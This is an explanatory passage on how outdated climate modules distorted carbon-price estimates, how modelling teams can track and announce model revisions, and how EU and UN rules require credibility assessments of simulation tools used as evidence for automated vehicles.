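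In 2021, Simon Dietz, Frederick van der Ploeg, Armon Rezai and Frank Venmans compared the climate modules of several leading economic models with current climate science and found two common faults. In most modules, warming followed emissions far too slowly. Few accounted for oceans and forests absorbing a smaller share of carbon dioxide as they fill up and the world warms. When the researchers put different climate modules into the same economic model, the faulty ones produced optimal carbon prices that were too low, and those that delayed warming too much made the price depend too heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which the model reduces the value of future harm.

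If a module postpones a given amount of damage by 40 years, the present value of that damage falls by 69% at a discount rate of 3% and by 33% at a rate of 1%. The delay therefore also makes the present value more sensitive to the discount rate. Economists have argued for decades about the right rate, but part of the disagreement over carbon prices came from a delay that climate scientists no longer believed in.

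For the 2023 version of DICE, Lint Barrage and Nordhaus replaced the carbon cycle with one in which the natural sinks weaken. The new carbon cycle is based on FAIR, a simple model that climate scientists maintain. Their estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide rose substantially, but they also revised the discount rates and other parts, so the increase does not measure the effect of the climate module alone.

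The newer climate science was published in journals, but climate scientists had no list of the people who had copied an older equation, so they couldn't notify them directly. A modelling team could send each known user a short change notice stating what changed, which outputs it affects and which earlier results need rechecking. This requires the team to record who has the model, and each trained policy to be labelled with the version number of the model it came from.

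The optimizing team also needs a named owner who receives notices of changes and decides whether each one calls for a new search, a new trial or no action. Without an owner, each user can reasonably assume that somebody else is keeping the equations up to date. The owner should also hear from the people who run the real system, since a new sensor or a rewired power supply can make a model out of date even if its code hasn't changed.

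The owner must weigh each model update against the delay it causes. A policy retrained in a new version of the model has to go through the stages again, so a team that accepts every small revision may never finish a trial.

### Rules on simulated evidence for automated driving

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires a credibility assessment of the simulation tools when a manufacturer uses simulated tests as evidence. The manufacturer has to show what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce reference data, and what training their users need. It also has to show that the tools' data and algorithms are sound, and that the tools suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

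The United Nations now has similar rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and that manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Good simulation results alone are therefore not enough. In June, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The European Union, China, Japan and the United States were among their supporters.

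The March draft relied on an assurance process instead of stated performance metrics, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That probably leaves manufacturers to argue that a simulator is accurate enough and assessors to judge the argument. A fixed accuracy threshold would be easier to check, but the robotics results suggest that one would be hard to choose, because the same simulator can rank policies perfectly under one kind of change and no better than chance under another.

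Two weeks before the adoption, a proposed amendment to the global technical regulation included a requirement that manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to *ADS* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. This is close to a legal requirement for a handoff record. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that guidance on how to satisfy the rules was still in draft in the spring, with a revised version due in September.

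Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after deployment and report how they perform. If manufacturers keep the predictions from their simulated tests, they can compare them with those reports to find which situations the simulator got wrong.
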